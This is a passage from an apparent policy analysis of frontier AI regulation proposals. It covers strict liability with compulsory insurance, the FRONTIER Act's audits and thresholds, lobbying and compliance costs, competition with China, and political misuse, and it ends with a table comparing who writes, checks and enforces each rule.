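| Strict liability, but the company can pay only $2 billion | $40 million | $20 million | No |
| Strict liability with $10 billion of compulsory insurance | $200 million in premiums | $100 million in premiums | Yes |

Strict liability works in the example only if the company can pay. If a disaster would bankrupt it, a larger disaster costs it nothing extra. Compulsory insurance addresses this problem by requiring the company to buy enough coverage before training or releasing a model. The insurer would inspect the company's safeguards and charge less for better ones, as the nuclear industry's insurer does for well-run plants. A regulator would check that the company was insured, and injured people would enforce the liability in court.

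Lawmakers have begun with more modest ideas. A House Democrat has drafted a bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, and Hawley has said he will introduce his own liability bill.

Insurers would struggle to set the premiums. They price car insurance from millions of past accidents, but no AI catastrophe has happened yet. If insurers had to guess, they might reward the wrong safeguards. The largest disasters would also exceed what any insurer could pay, so the government would have to cover the rest or leave some victims uncompensated. Liability is therefore better suited to harms like a costly cyberattack than to the loss of control over advanced AI, after which there might be nobody able to sue.

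### The costs and dangers of stronger rules

#### Rules that suit the largest companies

Large companies have asked for many of these rules, which makes some people suspicious. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) examines recent statements by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It finds a variety of proposals but no clear rules, and notes resistance from competitors, advocates and governments.

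OpenAI published a plan for federal regulation on June 2, 2026, the week Altman met congressional leaders. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the plan would copy the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois into federal law and stop states from making their own. The FRONTIER Act followed seven weeks later and combines similar duties with similar limits on the states.

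That resemblance doesn't prove that OpenAI shaped the bill. The bill's main sponsors released an earlier draft the same week as OpenAI's plan, and Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that this draft already included independent verifiers. But if Congress blocks stricter state laws, companies need to influence only one set of rules. Congress could reduce the risk of such influence by setting a national minimum and letting states go beyond it. The FRONTIER Act at least leaves general laws in place, so attorneys general could presumably still bring consumer protection cases like California's suit against OpenAI.

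#### Costs for small companies

Critics also worry that only rich companies could afford to comply. This objection is weak against the FRONTIER Act's audits, because a company that has spent $1 billion on AI can pay an auditor. It is much stronger against compulsory insurance, because a startup that needed $10 billion of coverage before releasing its first model might never release one. Lawmakers could base the required coverage on a model's capabilities, but a small company with a dangerous model would still face a large bill.

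#### Rules that become outdated

Technical rules can also become outdated within months. The FRONTIER Act tries to deal with this by requiring officials to review the rules for safety policies every year and to revoke a verifier's license if its methods become obsolete. But the Act has a serious gap because it covers only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and officials may raise this threshold but not lower it. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less, so some of the world's most capable models would not be subject to verification or emergency orders. Letting officials lower the threshold as well would help.

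#### Competition with China

Cruz describes AI as an economic and ideological race with China. If American companies had to slow down and Chinese companies did not, the less careful developers might take the lead. The size of this risk depends on the rule. An audit that runs alongside normal work causes little delay. A 45-day review could take up much of a lead of a few months, although companies could finish their own tests at the same time. A long pause or a ban would be much riskier without an international agreement, which is the best argument for trying to reach one even if it takes longer than a year.

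#### Political misuse

An official who can block a dangerous model can also threaten a company for other reasons, as critics say the Pentagon did when it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* cites that dispute and criticizes governments for regulating "when politically expedient". It calls for an independent layer of accountability that represents the public interest.

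The FRONTIER Act has several protections against misuse. The commerce secretary would have to give written reasons for a final order and prove the case at a hearing if the company asked for one. A federal court could review the order, and Congress would receive a copy. But the secretary serves the president and could act even if the department's AI security official disagreed. Cruz's suggestion of independent judges has merit. Congress could require a judge's approval within days of any emergency order, so that officials could act quickly but a judge would make the final decision.

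### How the proposals compare

The table applies the four questions from the background section to each proposal. Where no bill specifies a proposal's details, the entries are based on the version described above.

| Proposal | Who writes the rule | Who checks compliance | Who can compel the company | Who can change the rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate boards with their own staff | The company and the attorneys general | The attorneys general | The attorneys general, in court | Both sides together |
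| Published governance documents | Delaware's legislature | Anyone who reads them | Whoever the law empowers | Delaware's legislature |
| A wider right to sue | The legislature writes the duties, and the company writes its mission | The designated plaintiff | A court | The legislature |
| Yearly compliance audit | The company, within federal minimums | An auditor the company hires | Federal and state attorneys general | The company can change its policy, and Congress the duty |
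| Licensed verifier | Congress and the Commerce Department | A verifier the company hires | Attorneys general, or the commerce secretary in an emergency | Congress and the Commerce Department |
| Evaluator inside the company | The legislature | The evaluator | A public official | The legislature |
| AI Safety Board | Congress and the board | The board | The federal government | Congress and the board |
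| Licensing | Congress and the Energy Department | The Energy Department | The Energy Department, by withholding approval | Congress and the Energy Department |
| Ban on superintelligence | Congress | The federal government | The federal government | Congress |
| Global framework | Governments, by agreement | An independent international body | Each government, in its own territory | The governments together |
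| Strict liability and compulsory insurance | The legislature | Insurers before any harm, and courts afterward | Injured people, and a regulator for the insurance | The legislature |
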